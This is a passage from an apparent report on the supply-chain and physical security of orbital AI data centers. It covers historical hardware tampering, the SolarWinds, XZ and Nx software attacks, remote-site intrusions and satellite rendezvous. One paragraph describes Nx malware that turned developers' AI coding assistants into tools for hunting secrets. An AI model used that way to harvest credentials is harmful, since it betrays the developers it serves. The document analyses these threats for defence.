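The United States used the same method. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article that became public in May 2014, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers. Staff took the packages to a secret location, opened them, installed a "beacon" that would later contact the agency, repacked them and sent them on. One beacon first contacted the agency after several months and gave it a way into the customer's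 network. An archive's summary of the article identifies that customer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment.

The alteration could also be in firmware. An NSA catalog listed a tool called DEITYBOUNCE, which someone with no technical training could install from a USB stick during an interception. It could then run when the machine was switched on.

The manufacturer may not know that its equipment was altered. TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers* reports that, after photographs appeared to show NSA staff opening a box with a Cisco logo, a Cisco spokesman said any tampering had happened without the company's knowledge or permission. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such reports were hurting sales of American technology (Scuiletti, 2014). A satellite builder who trusts a chipmaker also has to trust everyone who handles the chips in transit.

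### A spacecraft borrowed for a night

The CIA once got inside a Soviet spacecraft in much the same way. The Soviet Union had sent an upper stage from its Lunik moon program abroad with a traveling exhibition. Intelligence officers examined it after one show and found that what looked like a mock-up was a real stage with the engine and most of the electronics removed. The agency then returned for a closer look at the factory markings, a visit that Popular Science's *The CIA's Bold Kidnapping of a Soviet Spacecraft* dates to late 1959 or 1960.

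Finer, a member of the team, describes that night in *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*. The CIA arranged for the Lunik to be on the last truck to leave the exhibition grounds, because the Soviet official checking in crates at the rail yard had no way to contact his colleagues at the exhibition. Once agents were sure that no Soviets were escorting the truck, they stopped it, put the driver in a hotel for the night and took the crate to a rented salvage yard.

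Four men entered through the roof of the crate. Two took off their shoes to avoid scratching the metal and squeezed into the nose, while the others undid about 130 bolts at the tail. They had to cut a wire with a stamped Soviet seal to reach the area around the payload. Colleagues elsewhere in the city made a new wire, seal and stamp before the team had finished. The men left at 4 a.m., and three hours later the Soviet official checked in the crate without any sign of surprise. Finer wrote that nothing indicated the Soviets had ever noticed.

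The team took away photographs, notes and two electrical couplings, which let analysts identify the probable manufacturer and three suppliers of electrical parts. Finer doesn't mention them adding anything, but they had the spacecraft open for much of the night, and a typewriter bug took half an hour to install. A list of suppliers would also be useful to anyone planning to sabotage the next spacecraft.

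The Soviet seal failed because the CIA could copy it within hours. When the NSA sent replacement equipment to Moscow in 1984, it used seals that would be much harder to copy. Maneki describes plastic bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could reproduce, staples with microscopic markings, and light sensors that recorded when anyone opened a trailer door. The NSA also took apart and X-rayed every item before shipment, so that it had a record to compare the item with later. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the equipment.

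### When the seller works for the attacker

Seals protect equipment only after it leaves the factory. For decades, governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence had owned it since 1970. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, using classified histories written by the two agencies. The Daily Herald carried the Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

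A cipher machine combines the message with a long stream of characters that should look random. In 1967, before the purchase, Crypto began selling an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had realized that an electronic circuit could produce a stream that seemed endless and random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. This could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. Crypto sold secure versions to friendly governments and weakened ones to most others. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

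The machines contained no extra part for an inspector to find. The two agencies required that any weakness escape the usual statistical tests and be easy to pass off as a mistake if someone found it. Some of Crypto's engineers became suspicious anyway. Two, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

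Customers' suspicions had little effect. Argentina challenged Crypto AG after the Falklands War in 1982, but an adviser who secretly worked with the CIA persuaded the Argentines that the company's main machine was unbreakable. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, held him for nine months and then resumed buying from the company almost at once. The CIA owned the company until 2018.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, because they suspected its ties to the West. Switzerland bought Crypto's machines, but its authorities could examine them and influence their design. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) concludes that the authorities never received weakened machines from the company. But another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the federal government, which discovered the problem sometime between 2002 and 2008. Being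 able to inspect the equipment seems to have helped Switzerland more than buying from a domestic company did.

Changing suppliers may not help either. Former officials told the Post that the CIA used money from Crypto to buy a second encryption company and support a third. Space Fabric's use of two chip manufacturers makes an attack harder, but an agency with enough money and patience might compromise both.

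Israel went further and created its own sellers of altered equipment. On September 17, 2024, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese officials counted 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024).

Superville (2024), in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*, reports that the walkie-talkie operation had begun ten years earlier. The pager operation began in 2022, after Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, learned that Hezbollah was buying from the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo. Mossad used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick Gold Apollo into working with it. It then advertised a bulkier pager as waterproof and long-lasting, and Hezbollah was using 5,000 of them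 by September 2024.

Hezbollah used pagers because they made it harder for Israel to track and spy on its members. Like moving a computer into orbit, using pagers was a sensible defense against one kind of attack, but it left the group dependent on whoever supplied the equipment.

The explosive in Hezbollah's pagers was inside the battery pack, and officials described it as virtually undetectable even in a dismantled pager, according to Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*. Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah did open some of the pagers and may have X-rayed them. These claims come from people with a reason to praise the operation, but no inspection by Hezbollah stopped it.

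### Genuine updates with something added

An attacker who alters software can reach thousands of customers at once without touching a package. In 2019, attackers broke into the systems of SolarWinds, which makes the network-monitoring program Orion. They put malware on the server that turned the developers' source code into the finished product. Whenever the server built a new version of Orion, the malware substituted an altered source file and restored the original afterwards. The developers could so read their code and see nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the altered program with its genuine key.

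SolarWinds began distributing the altered versions in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The added code waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who then broke further into the systems of a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation came to light in December 2020 because FireEye, a security company that was among the victims, noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

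XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, did useful work for about two years and gained permission to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. They hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and a script in the published package extracted it when someone built the software. On some systems, anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands through SSH, a common program for remote login.

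Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after about five weeks because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, so few computers in regular use were affected. The discovery was partly luck, since a more efficient backdoor might not have slowed the logins. But Freund could investigate because the software was public and he had a copy running in front of him.

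In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing key for Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, and released versions that searched developers' computers for passwords and keys. If the malware found coding assistants from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, it used them to look for valuable files too. It then posted what it had collected on the victims' own public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users noticed within hours. A version that was harder to notice could have been much more useful to a spy if it had reached the computer of an engineer who signs satellite software.

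Software updates for an AI satellite pass through the same kinds of build servers and public packages that were compromised in the SolarWinds and XZ attacks. The satellite's signature check would have accepted the SolarWinds update because it was validly signed. An operator who waited a few months before installing new releases would have avoided the XZ backdoor, but would also have gone without security fixes during those months.

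### Accusations without a public exhibit

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's statements, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer investigation in 2021.

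Schneier (2024), in *Israel's Pager Attacks and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, cites the Bloomberg report as an example of the danger but leaves out the denials. Such an implant is technically possible, and the NSA's interceptions show that states do alter equipment before delivery. But eight years after the report, nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, although Bloomberg said that some of the world's best-equipped technology companies had them. This makes an operation on the scale Bloomberg described seem unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has altered a few boards for one target.

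On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they have no kill switches or spyware either.

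Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and the Chinese government wanted buyers to switch to Chinese chips. An independent laboratory would struggle to settle the matter, because checking a chip under an electron microscope means comparing it with its design files, which Nvidia doesn't publish. Without evidence of a backdoor, the H20 doesn't belong among the confirmed cases, but a Chinese company that put it in a satellite would largely have to take Nvidia's word that it has none.

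### How the tampering came to light

The table shows how long each confirmed alteration went undiscovered, or at least unexposed. It omits the Lunik because the CIA isn't known to have altered it.

| Case | Alteration | Time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Embassy typewriters | Bugs added in transit | 8 years | A tip from an ally, then X-rays |
| Crypto AG | Weak ciphers designed in | About 50 years | Leaked intelligence histories |
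| NSA interceptions | Beacons added in transit | Unknown | Leaked NSA documents |
| Hezbollah walkie-talkies | Explosives built in | 10 years | The attackers set them off |
| Hezbollah pagers | Explosives built in | Up to 2 years | The attackers set them off |
| SolarWinds | Code added during the build | 9 months | An unfamiliar phone on an account |
| XZ Utils | Code added by a developer | 5 weeks | Slow logins |
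| Nx | Code added with a stolen key | Hours | Users noticed the malware |

The hardware alterations went undetected for years and the software ones for months or less. One reason may be that thousands of people have copies of the same software and any of them can examine it, whereas the Soviets altered only sixteen typewriters, which only embassy and consulate staff could access. The comparison is uneven, though, because the table omits operations that are still secret, which could include a software backdoor that has gone undetected for 20 years.

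Owners rarely discovered altered hardware by themselves. The typewriters are the only case in the table where taking the equipment apart exposed the tampering, and the NSA took them apart because of a warning. A warning would have been little use without access to the machines. The inspectors who found the antenna in the chimney in 1978 had a good clue but learned nothing from it because nobody fully examined the typewriters. A satellite operator who noticed a strange radio signal from orbit would have a similar clue but couldn't open the computer to investigate.

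Unusual behavior, such as a slow login, provided the clues to the software attacks, and an operator could look for similar signs in orbit. The operator can also download a copy of the satellite's software and analyze it on the ground, provided the software that sends the copy hasn't been tampered with. If a circuit is hidden in a chip, the operator can only observe what the chip does. The Soviets switched their bugs off during inspections, and the NSA's beacon took months to call back. An implant could easily stay inactive for longer than the three weeks of tests on Google's satellite.

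### Where an AI satellite is exposed

Orbital data centers rely on parts from many companies. *Cyber Attacks in Orbit* (Host, 2026) summarizes US government reports whose listed risks include worldwide supply chains, hardware implants and commercial parts without adequate built-in security. One of these reports notes that spacecraft often fly for ten years or longer and that their design can be difficult or impossible to upgrade after launch.

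Buying ordinary commercial processors from a large stock gives a satellite builder some protection, because an attacker at the factory can't easily tell which chips will fly. The attacker would have to alter many chips to be sure of reaching the satellite, which raises the chance that another customer finds the change. This protection is lost once someone labels a shipment with the satellite company's name. The NSA could pick out individual shipments because it knew who had ordered them, and a special order of processors for space would be easy to recognize.

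Purchased modules, such as radios, flight computers and power controllers, come with their own chips and firmware, which the buyer often can't examine in detail. Some commonly used radio modules have serious accidental flaws, so a deliberate weakness could pass for a mistake, as Crypto's owners intended theirs to. A hidden function in a radio would be especially useful to an attacker because the radio can receive commands and send back the results.

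On a shared launch, a finished satellite may travel a long way and then wait near other customers' hardware and the launch company's staff. A good seal and a constant guard would make the Lunik operation hard to repeat there. Someone still has to check the seal and know what to do if it looks wrong. Delaying one satellite is expensive, and the shared rocket may launch without it.

An owner could buy several identical computers, launch one at random and take the others apart. If the owner bought four and an attacker had altered one, there would be a 75 percent chance of dismantling the altered one, though inspectors would still have to recognize the change. If the attacker had altered all four, the inspectors would have three chances to find the change. Buying extra computers to dismantle would be affordable for a small module, but much less so for a half-ton machine like Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy.

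Owners also need to keep records for as long as the satellite flies. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish when the bugged typewriters had arrived or who had used them. As a result, nobody could say exactly which secrets the Soviets had read. A satellite company that learned of a bad batch of chips in the fifth year of a mission would need to know which satellites carried them and which AI models and cryptographic keys had been on board.

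The Americans could remove their typewriters once they knew about the bugs, and SolarWinds' customers could disconnect Orion. If the fault is in a satellite's hardware, the owner can switch off the affected part, stop sending the satellite anything secret, or launch a replacement. None of these steps recovers model weights that have already leaked.

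## Cases in which remote sites on Earth were reached

Orbital data centers are too new to show how well distance protects them, but governments and businesses have long relied on distance to protect sites on Earth. In several cases, people reached the site anyway to steal information or destroy equipment.

### A naval cable in closed waters

In the 1970s, a communications cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk connected the Soviet naval base on the Kamchatka Peninsula with the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Vladivostok. The Soviet Union claimed the sea as its own, barred foreign vessels and laid sound detectors on the seabed to pick up intruders, according to Spotter Up's *Operation Ivy Bells*. Soviet commanders trusted cables like this one with military traffic they considered too sensitive for radio, according to *Experts say Soviets learned 'nothing new' from NBC show* (1986), an Associated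 Press story in The Washington Times.

The American submarine Halibut got in undetected. Blitz's *How Secret Underwater Wiretapping Helped End the Cold War* describes divers leaving a hidden compartment and walking along the seabed in complete darkness to tap the cable. The recording device was 20 feet long and weighed six tons, according to Rijmenants's *Operation Ivy Bells* (2009). Submarines returned twice a year to collect the recordings, which the NSA analyzed.

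The military news site SOFREP asks why the Soviets, who were famous for their ciphers, hadn't encrypted the line. They probably thought nobody could reach it. Encryption wouldn't have stopped the divers, but the NSA would have had to decipher the tapes. Distance did limit what the Americans gained, since a recording could be six months old by the time a submarine picked it up, which made it a poor source of warning about an imminent attack.

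In 1975, The New York Times reported that American submarines had tapped undersea cables on the Soviet coast, but the Soviets took about six more years to find the device in the Sea of Okhotsk. The operation ended because Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee with money problems, sold the secret to the Soviets for $35,000 around 1980. He gave them no documents and relied on his memory, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Spy Ronald W. Pelton to be Released from Prison* (2015) describes as excellent.

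In 1981, American satellites showed Soviet warships and a salvage ship anchored over the tapped cable. The submarine USS Parche went to retrieve the tapping device and found it gone, according to *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered*. Many details are still classified, and Blitz says only that the tapping lasted "maybe a decade or more".

### A submarine five kilometers down

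In 1968, the Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific with its whole crew. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up. American searchers then found the wreck about 1,800 miles northwest of Hawaii at a depth of 16,500 feet, or five kilometers, according to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*. The CIA decided to lift a 132-foot section weighing 1,750 tons.

*The Glomar Explorer* (2012) notes that the deepest salvage of a ship until then had been from 245 feet, and that the only object known to have been recovered from a depth like K-129's was a satellite capsule weighing a few hundred pounds. Anyone judging by earlier salvages would have considered K-129 safe from recovery. The CIA had a ship built for the job, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and pretended that it was for deep-sea mining.

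The crew began the lift on August 1, 1974. Sailors on Soviet ships watched closely but did not realize what was happening, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*. An owner who tracks every visitor to a remote site still has to work out what each one is doing there.

The diplomatic history association ADST (2016) says that about two-thirds of the submarine broke off and fell back to the seabed, and that the CIA dropped plans for a second attempt because only small fragments had survived the fall. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* instead attributes the decision to exposure, after burglars stole a document linking the ship to the agency and the Los Angeles Times published the story on February 7, 1975. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* calls the haul "of questionable value". The CIA still keeps secret exactly what it recovered.

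Project Azorian shows that a rich state may build a new machine to reach something it wants badly enough. It also shows that a wreck can be worth stealing, and a dead satellite left in orbit might be too. The project didn't test a deliberate defense, because the Soviet Union hadn't chosen the seabed as a hiding place.

### Drones over the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran struck data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The sites weren't remote, and AWS relied instead on the distance between copies. It divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power and cooling. The zones are up to 100 kilometers apart, close enough to exchange data quickly. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* points out that guards, fences and cameras protect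 the buildings against intruders but not missiles.

According to the incident log published by AWS (2026), the first strike hit at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. It started a fire in one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept running normally because its designers had planned for the loss of one zone.

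About 17 hours later, a second zone in the UAE lost power, and S3 began to fail. AWS issued its first alert about that failure about three minutes after it began investigating trouble in Bahrain, where a drone had come down near a data center. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that water used to fight the fires had added to the damage.

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the strikes simultaneous, but the two UAE zones failed most of a day apart. Nobody could repair the first zone in that time, so the delay didn't help. A system that can survive one loss is safe only if its owner can repair or replace what was lost before the next loss. In orbit, where no repair crew would come, this would mean having spare satellites already in place.

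Several large banks in the UAE and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, reported disruptions. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

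AWS at first expected to recover within hours. On March 2 it changed the estimate to at least a day, and on April 30 to several months. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere.

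Some customers may have had no copy abroad because the law didn't allow one. Christian explains that banks, hospitals and government agencies in the region often have to keep their data inside the country.

### Why three zones were not enough

Backup sites protect each other well against separate accidents, but like satellites with the same sabotaged chip, they can all fail from one cause. Suppose that each of three zones has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that the service stops if at least two fail. These figures are invented. If the failures are independent, the chance that the service stops is

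3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 0.005, this is about 1 in 13,000 a year. If the whole risk came instead from a war that had a 1 percent chance of breaking out each year and an even chance of hitting any given zone, each zone would still have a 0.5 percent risk. But half of such wars would disable at least two zones, so the chance that the service stops would be 1 in 200 a year.

Putting more distance between the copies helps if it takes some of them out of the war. The UAE is considering spreading a giant AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), but all the sites would still be within Iran's range. Oracle, another cloud company, is discussing "digital embassies" with its customers, which would let a government move its computing to another country while keeping control of it. Oracle also won't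 reveal where all its Gulf data centers are, an executive says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Secrecy offers only limited protection for buildings this large, and satellites can't be hidden because anyone can track their orbits.

### Data centers far behind the front

Ukraine's strikes on Russia in October 2026 show that distance from the front gives little protection. On October 8, a drone attack caused a fire at a data center in Sasovo belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. According to Khaama Press' *Ukraine Strikes Major Russian Tech Site*, the site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop AI models, and the company couldn't say whether the damaged equipment could be repaired. The next day, another attack disabled several modules of Yandex's 63-megawatt data center in Kaluga.

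Yandex confirmed the damage, but the attackers' target in Sasovo is less certain. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says either could have been the target.

Drones also hit a finance ministry data center near Gorodets, more than 600 miles from the front, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. The data center was one of two main sites that shared the tax service's work, so the other may have been able to take over.

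### A damaged cable in the Arctic

Google's satellite sent its haiku down to Svalbard, which has a satellite station with more than 100 antennas. The station was built that far north because satellites in polar orbits pass within its range on every circuit. Two fiber-optic cables connect the archipelago to the Norwegian mainland.

Early on January 7, 2022, one of Svalbard's two subsea fiber cables failed. The break was where the seabed drops from 300 to 2,700 meters, according to Polar Journal. The second cable kept carrying data but no longer had a backup. High North News' *Still Breach on Svalbard Fiber Cable* reported that more than a week later, the owner, Space Norway, was still waiting for equipment to help narrow down the location of the damage. By January 19, engineers had found a way to power the damaged cable from the Svalbard end, and they expected to repair it in February. Data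 Center Dynamics' *Svalbard cable damage caused by external influences* notes that the two cables run nearly parallel, five to ten kilometers apart, so one ship could damage both.

Nobody has established what damaged the Svalbard cable. Photographs described in heise online's *After failure of important submarine cable to Spitsbergen* show a severed outer layer, which let seawater reach the copper that carries power to the cable's amplifiers. The police suspected human activity, though probably not a deliberate act. They later dropped the case for lack of evidence, and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) still calls the cause uncertain. Somebody had severed cables of an undersea surveillance network off Norway the year before, according to The War Zone's *Undersea Cable Connecting Norway With Arctic Satellite Station Has Been Mysteriously Severed*. The earlier incident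 isn't evidence of sabotage at Svalbard, though it makes sabotage there easier to imagine.

In the busier Baltic Sea, by contrast, Swedish authorities seized a suspected ship and secured evidence early after a cable between Sweden and Latvia was damaged in January 2025. This allowed them to conclude that the damage was accidental, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025). The operator of a satellite that suddenly stopped transmitting would probably be in a position closer to Space Norway's, with little physical evidence to tell an attack from a fault.

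### Theft needs a return trip

A thief has to reach the site, work there without interruption and bring something home, while someone who wants to destroy the site only has to get a weapon there once. Distance makes each of the thief's steps harder, and it probably kept all but a few states away from the Okhotsk cable and K-129. Distance gave much less protection against drones that flew one way and didn't need to stay hidden. Several states also have weapons that can reach satellites.

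Owners also notice destruction much sooner than they notice a tap. AWS was investigating about 20 minutes after the first strike, while the Soviet navy used a tapped cable for years without noticing. The cable's remote location kept casual intruders away, but it also hid the divers. In a busy harbor, somebody might have noticed a submarine that came back twice a year.

There is less evidence that distance makes owners careless. The Soviet navy's unencrypted cable in the Sea of Okhotsk supports the idea, but Space Norway had paid for a spare cable, and law or cost may have limited the options of the AWS customers who lost data. The Space Fabric prototype's unencrypted memory shows that designers of space hardware face the same temptation as the Soviet navy to skip encryption on equipment that is hard to reach.

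### Places that nobody attacked

These cases can't show how often distance protects a site. There may be many remote sites that nobody has attacked, but they leave almost no record because their owners have no reason to announce that nothing happened. Successful thefts can also stay secret. Rijmenants writes that the United States went on to tap other Soviet cables around the world, and the Okhotsk tap might have lasted longer if Pelton had kept quiet.

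A data center in a desert or a disused mine may have gone 20 years without an intrusion because it was hard to reach, or because it held nothing that a capable adversary wanted. The same uncertainty will apply to the first orbital data centers. If a satellite runs a freely available model like Gemma 4 for five years and nobody steals the model, that will be weak evidence that the satellite is secure.

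## Records of spacecraft approaching and capturing other spacecraft

The American divers could reach the Okhotsk cable because a navy submarine took them there. The equivalent in space is a spacecraft that can match another's orbit and stay beside it. The United States, Russia and China have all flown such spacecraft, sometimes close to satellites whose owners had not agreed to it.

Many of these approaches and captures took place in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. Orbital data centers are planned for much lower orbits.

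### Looking and listening

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force began work on SAINT, a satellite meant to approach and inspect Soviet spacecraft and perhaps disable them, but canceled it in 1962. Since 2014, the United States has flown inspection satellites near geostationary orbit under its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP), and they have approached Russian and Chinese satellites. In late 2024, an American and a French military satellite maneuvered together near another country's satellite. Trud's *Как Космическото командване на ВВС на САЩ се подготвя за война*, a Bulgarian version of a report in The Economist, describes the maneuvers but doesn't name the country.

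Inspector spacecraft mostly take pictures. *Шпион — находка для инспектора*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports an unconfirmed suspicion that three American craft released in June 2025 carry X-ray equipment to examine the insides of other satellites. An X-ray image might show how a computer is laid out, but it wouldn't show the data in its memory.

Russia's two Luch satellites seem to have approached other satellites to intercept their signals. Digi24's *Rusia și noua cursă a spionajului orbital* reports that between 2014 and 2021, the first Luch parked near at least 22 communications satellites, usually about 70 kilometers away, for weeks or months at a time. That was close enough to pick up signals that ground stations were sending to those satellites, because a radio beam a quarter of a degree wide spreads to nearly 160 kilometers across by the time it reaches geostationary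 orbit.

The second Luch has approached 17 European satellites since its launch in 2023. Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's space command, said he assumes both Luch craft intercepted their targets' command links, according to Mediafax's *Nave spațiale spion ale Rusiei au interceptat sateliți cheie ai Europei*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. A European intelligence official said that many older satellites receive unencrypted commands, which Russia might be able to record and later use to imitate the operators. These are officials' suspicions, and nobody has published an intercepted command.

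An eavesdropper would learn much less this way from a well-designed orbital data center, which would encrypt its data and send it by laser. A laser beam is typically only tens of meters across after 1,000 kilometers, so the eavesdropping spacecraft would have to fly almost directly in its path.

### Five hundred meters from ICEYE-X36

The closest known approach without permission took place in October 2026, in the kind of orbit that data centers will use. The target was ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite that orbits at about 550 kilometers and belongs to the American branch of the Finnish company ICEYE. The company supplies images to Ukraine, though nobody has confirmed that this satellite takes them.

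Russia launched six small military satellites in April, and in May several of them shifted their orbits to line up with the satellite ICEYE-X36. One of them, Kosmos 2614, passed 13 kilometers from it on May 29, according to Supercluster. On October 12 another, Kosmos 2612, changed its speed by about 28 meters a second to reach ICEYE-X36's altitude. Three days later it closed from 350 kilometers to less than five within a few hours, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Un satellite militaire russe s'approche à 500 mètres d'un satellite d'ICEYE* (2026). The American tracking company LeoLabs put the closest distance at about 500 meters.

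Kosmos 2612 stayed until October 19, moving ahead of the ICEYE satellite and falling behind it again, and then withdrew under control. MercoPress' *A Russian satellite shadows a US one for days* (2026) reports that astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell said it appeared to be the first known encounter in low orbit between two working satellites without one operator's consent. Russia has not explained the maneuver, and there are no reports of damage. *Checkmate?*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, says the satellites used too much fuel for intimidation alone to be a likely motive, and suggests intelligence gathering or jamming.

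A state can therefore bring a spacecraft to within 500 meters of someone else's satellite. Closing that distance and capturing the satellite is harder, and the evidence for that comes from satellites whose owners wanted the approach.

### Docking, towing and bringing satellites home

In February 2020, Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle-1 (MEV-1) docked with Intelsat 901, a 19-year-old communications satellite that was running out of fuel and had not been designed for docking. MEV-1 pushed a probe into the nozzle of the satellite's main engine, pulled the two craft together and took over the steering. Many satellites have a similar nozzle, so a spacecraft doesn't necessarily need a docking port to capture one. However, Intelsat cooperated by supplying drawings of its satellite and holding it steady.

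In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese BeiDou navigation satellite and towed it out of the geostationary ring. In July 2025 it met Shijian-25, a Chinese craft built to test refueling. The two appear to have docked, and they separated in November. Refueling matters for security because a spacecraft's fuel limits how many satellites it can reach.

Similar tools are now appearing in low orbit. A Chinese commercial satellite, Yuxing-3 06, has simulated refueling there with a flexible robotic arm, according to People's Daily's *China's new 'space gas station' satellite breaks new ground for in-orbit servicing*. No other satellite took part in the test.

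The Space Shuttle is the only spacecraft publicly known to have brought stranded satellites back to Earth. In February 1984, motor failures left two communications satellites, Indonesia's Palapa B2 and Western Union's Westar 6, in orbits too low to be useful. Ground controllers spent months moving them to a height the Shuttle could reach and slowing their spin. In November, the astronaut Joseph Allen flew to Palapa B2 with a jetpack, pushed a pole into its spent motor and stopped its rotation. The bracket for securing the satellite didn't fit, so Allen held the satellite by hand for a full orbit while Dale Gardner fastened it from below. The Shuttle brought both satellites back, and they returned to space in 1990.

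| Target | Visitor | Closest contact | Owner agreed | Target helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palapa B2 and Westar 6, 1984 | Space Shuttle | Returned to Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat 901, 2020 | MEV-1 | Docked | Yes | Yes |
| Dead BeiDou satellite, 2022 | Shijian-21 | Docked and towed | Yes | No |
| Shijian-21, 2025 | Shijian-25 | Apparently docked | Yes | Probably |
| At least 22 satellites, 2014–2021 | Luch | About 70 km | No | No |
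| ICEYE-X36, 2026 | Kosmos 2612 | About 500 m | No | No |

The owner had agreed to every contact in the table. There is no publicly known case of anyone taking secrets from another party's satellite by touching it. The dead BeiDou satellite is the most worrying precedent, because it shows that a spacecraft can seize a target without the target's help. A working satellite could do more to resist, for instance by firing its thrusters or starting to spin.

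A thief who captures a satellite still has to extract its data, which could involve bringing the satellite back to Earth. The Space Shuttle, which could return satellites, retired in 2011. The US Space Force's X-37B, an uncrewed spaceplane, also lands on a runway, but its cargo bay is about the size of a pickup truck's bed. It might hold a CubeSat like SpaceTEE's, but a Starmind satellite 70 meters across would have to come down in pieces.

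A thief could instead open the computer in orbit. In 2012 and 2013, NASA used a robot on the International Space Station to cut wires half a millimeter thick and unscrew caps on a practice module, to rehearse refueling satellites that weren't designed for it. Fitting an interposer to a running server would be much finer work, and the thief might know the machine's layout only from pictures. It looks possible for a state that spent years preparing, as the CIA did for K-129, but there is no sign that anyone has tried.

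### What it costs to get there

Engineers measure the cost of a rendezvous as a change in velocity, since this determines how much propellant the craft needs. The expensive part is usually the orbital plane, the flat surface through the Earth's center in which a satellite circles. Two satellites can fly at the same height and still cross paths at enormous speed because their planes differ. To turn its plane by an angle θ, a craft moving at speed v needs a velocity change of

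Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

At an altitude of 650 kilometers, v is about 7.5 kilometers a second. The last column of the table assumes a chemical engine with an exhaust speed of three kilometers a second.

| Change of plane | Velocity change | Propellant as share of starting mass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1° | 0.13 km/s | 4% |
| 10° | 1.3 km/s | 35% |
| 30° | 3.9 km/s | 73% |
| 90° | 10.7 km/s | 97% |

The Russian maneuvers in May fit the formula. *Is Russia Maneuvering to Threaten an ICEYE Satellite?*, a post by the company Integrity ISR, estimates that the satellites changed their velocity by about 105 meters a second to tilt their orbits by 0.8 degrees, and the formula gives 106.

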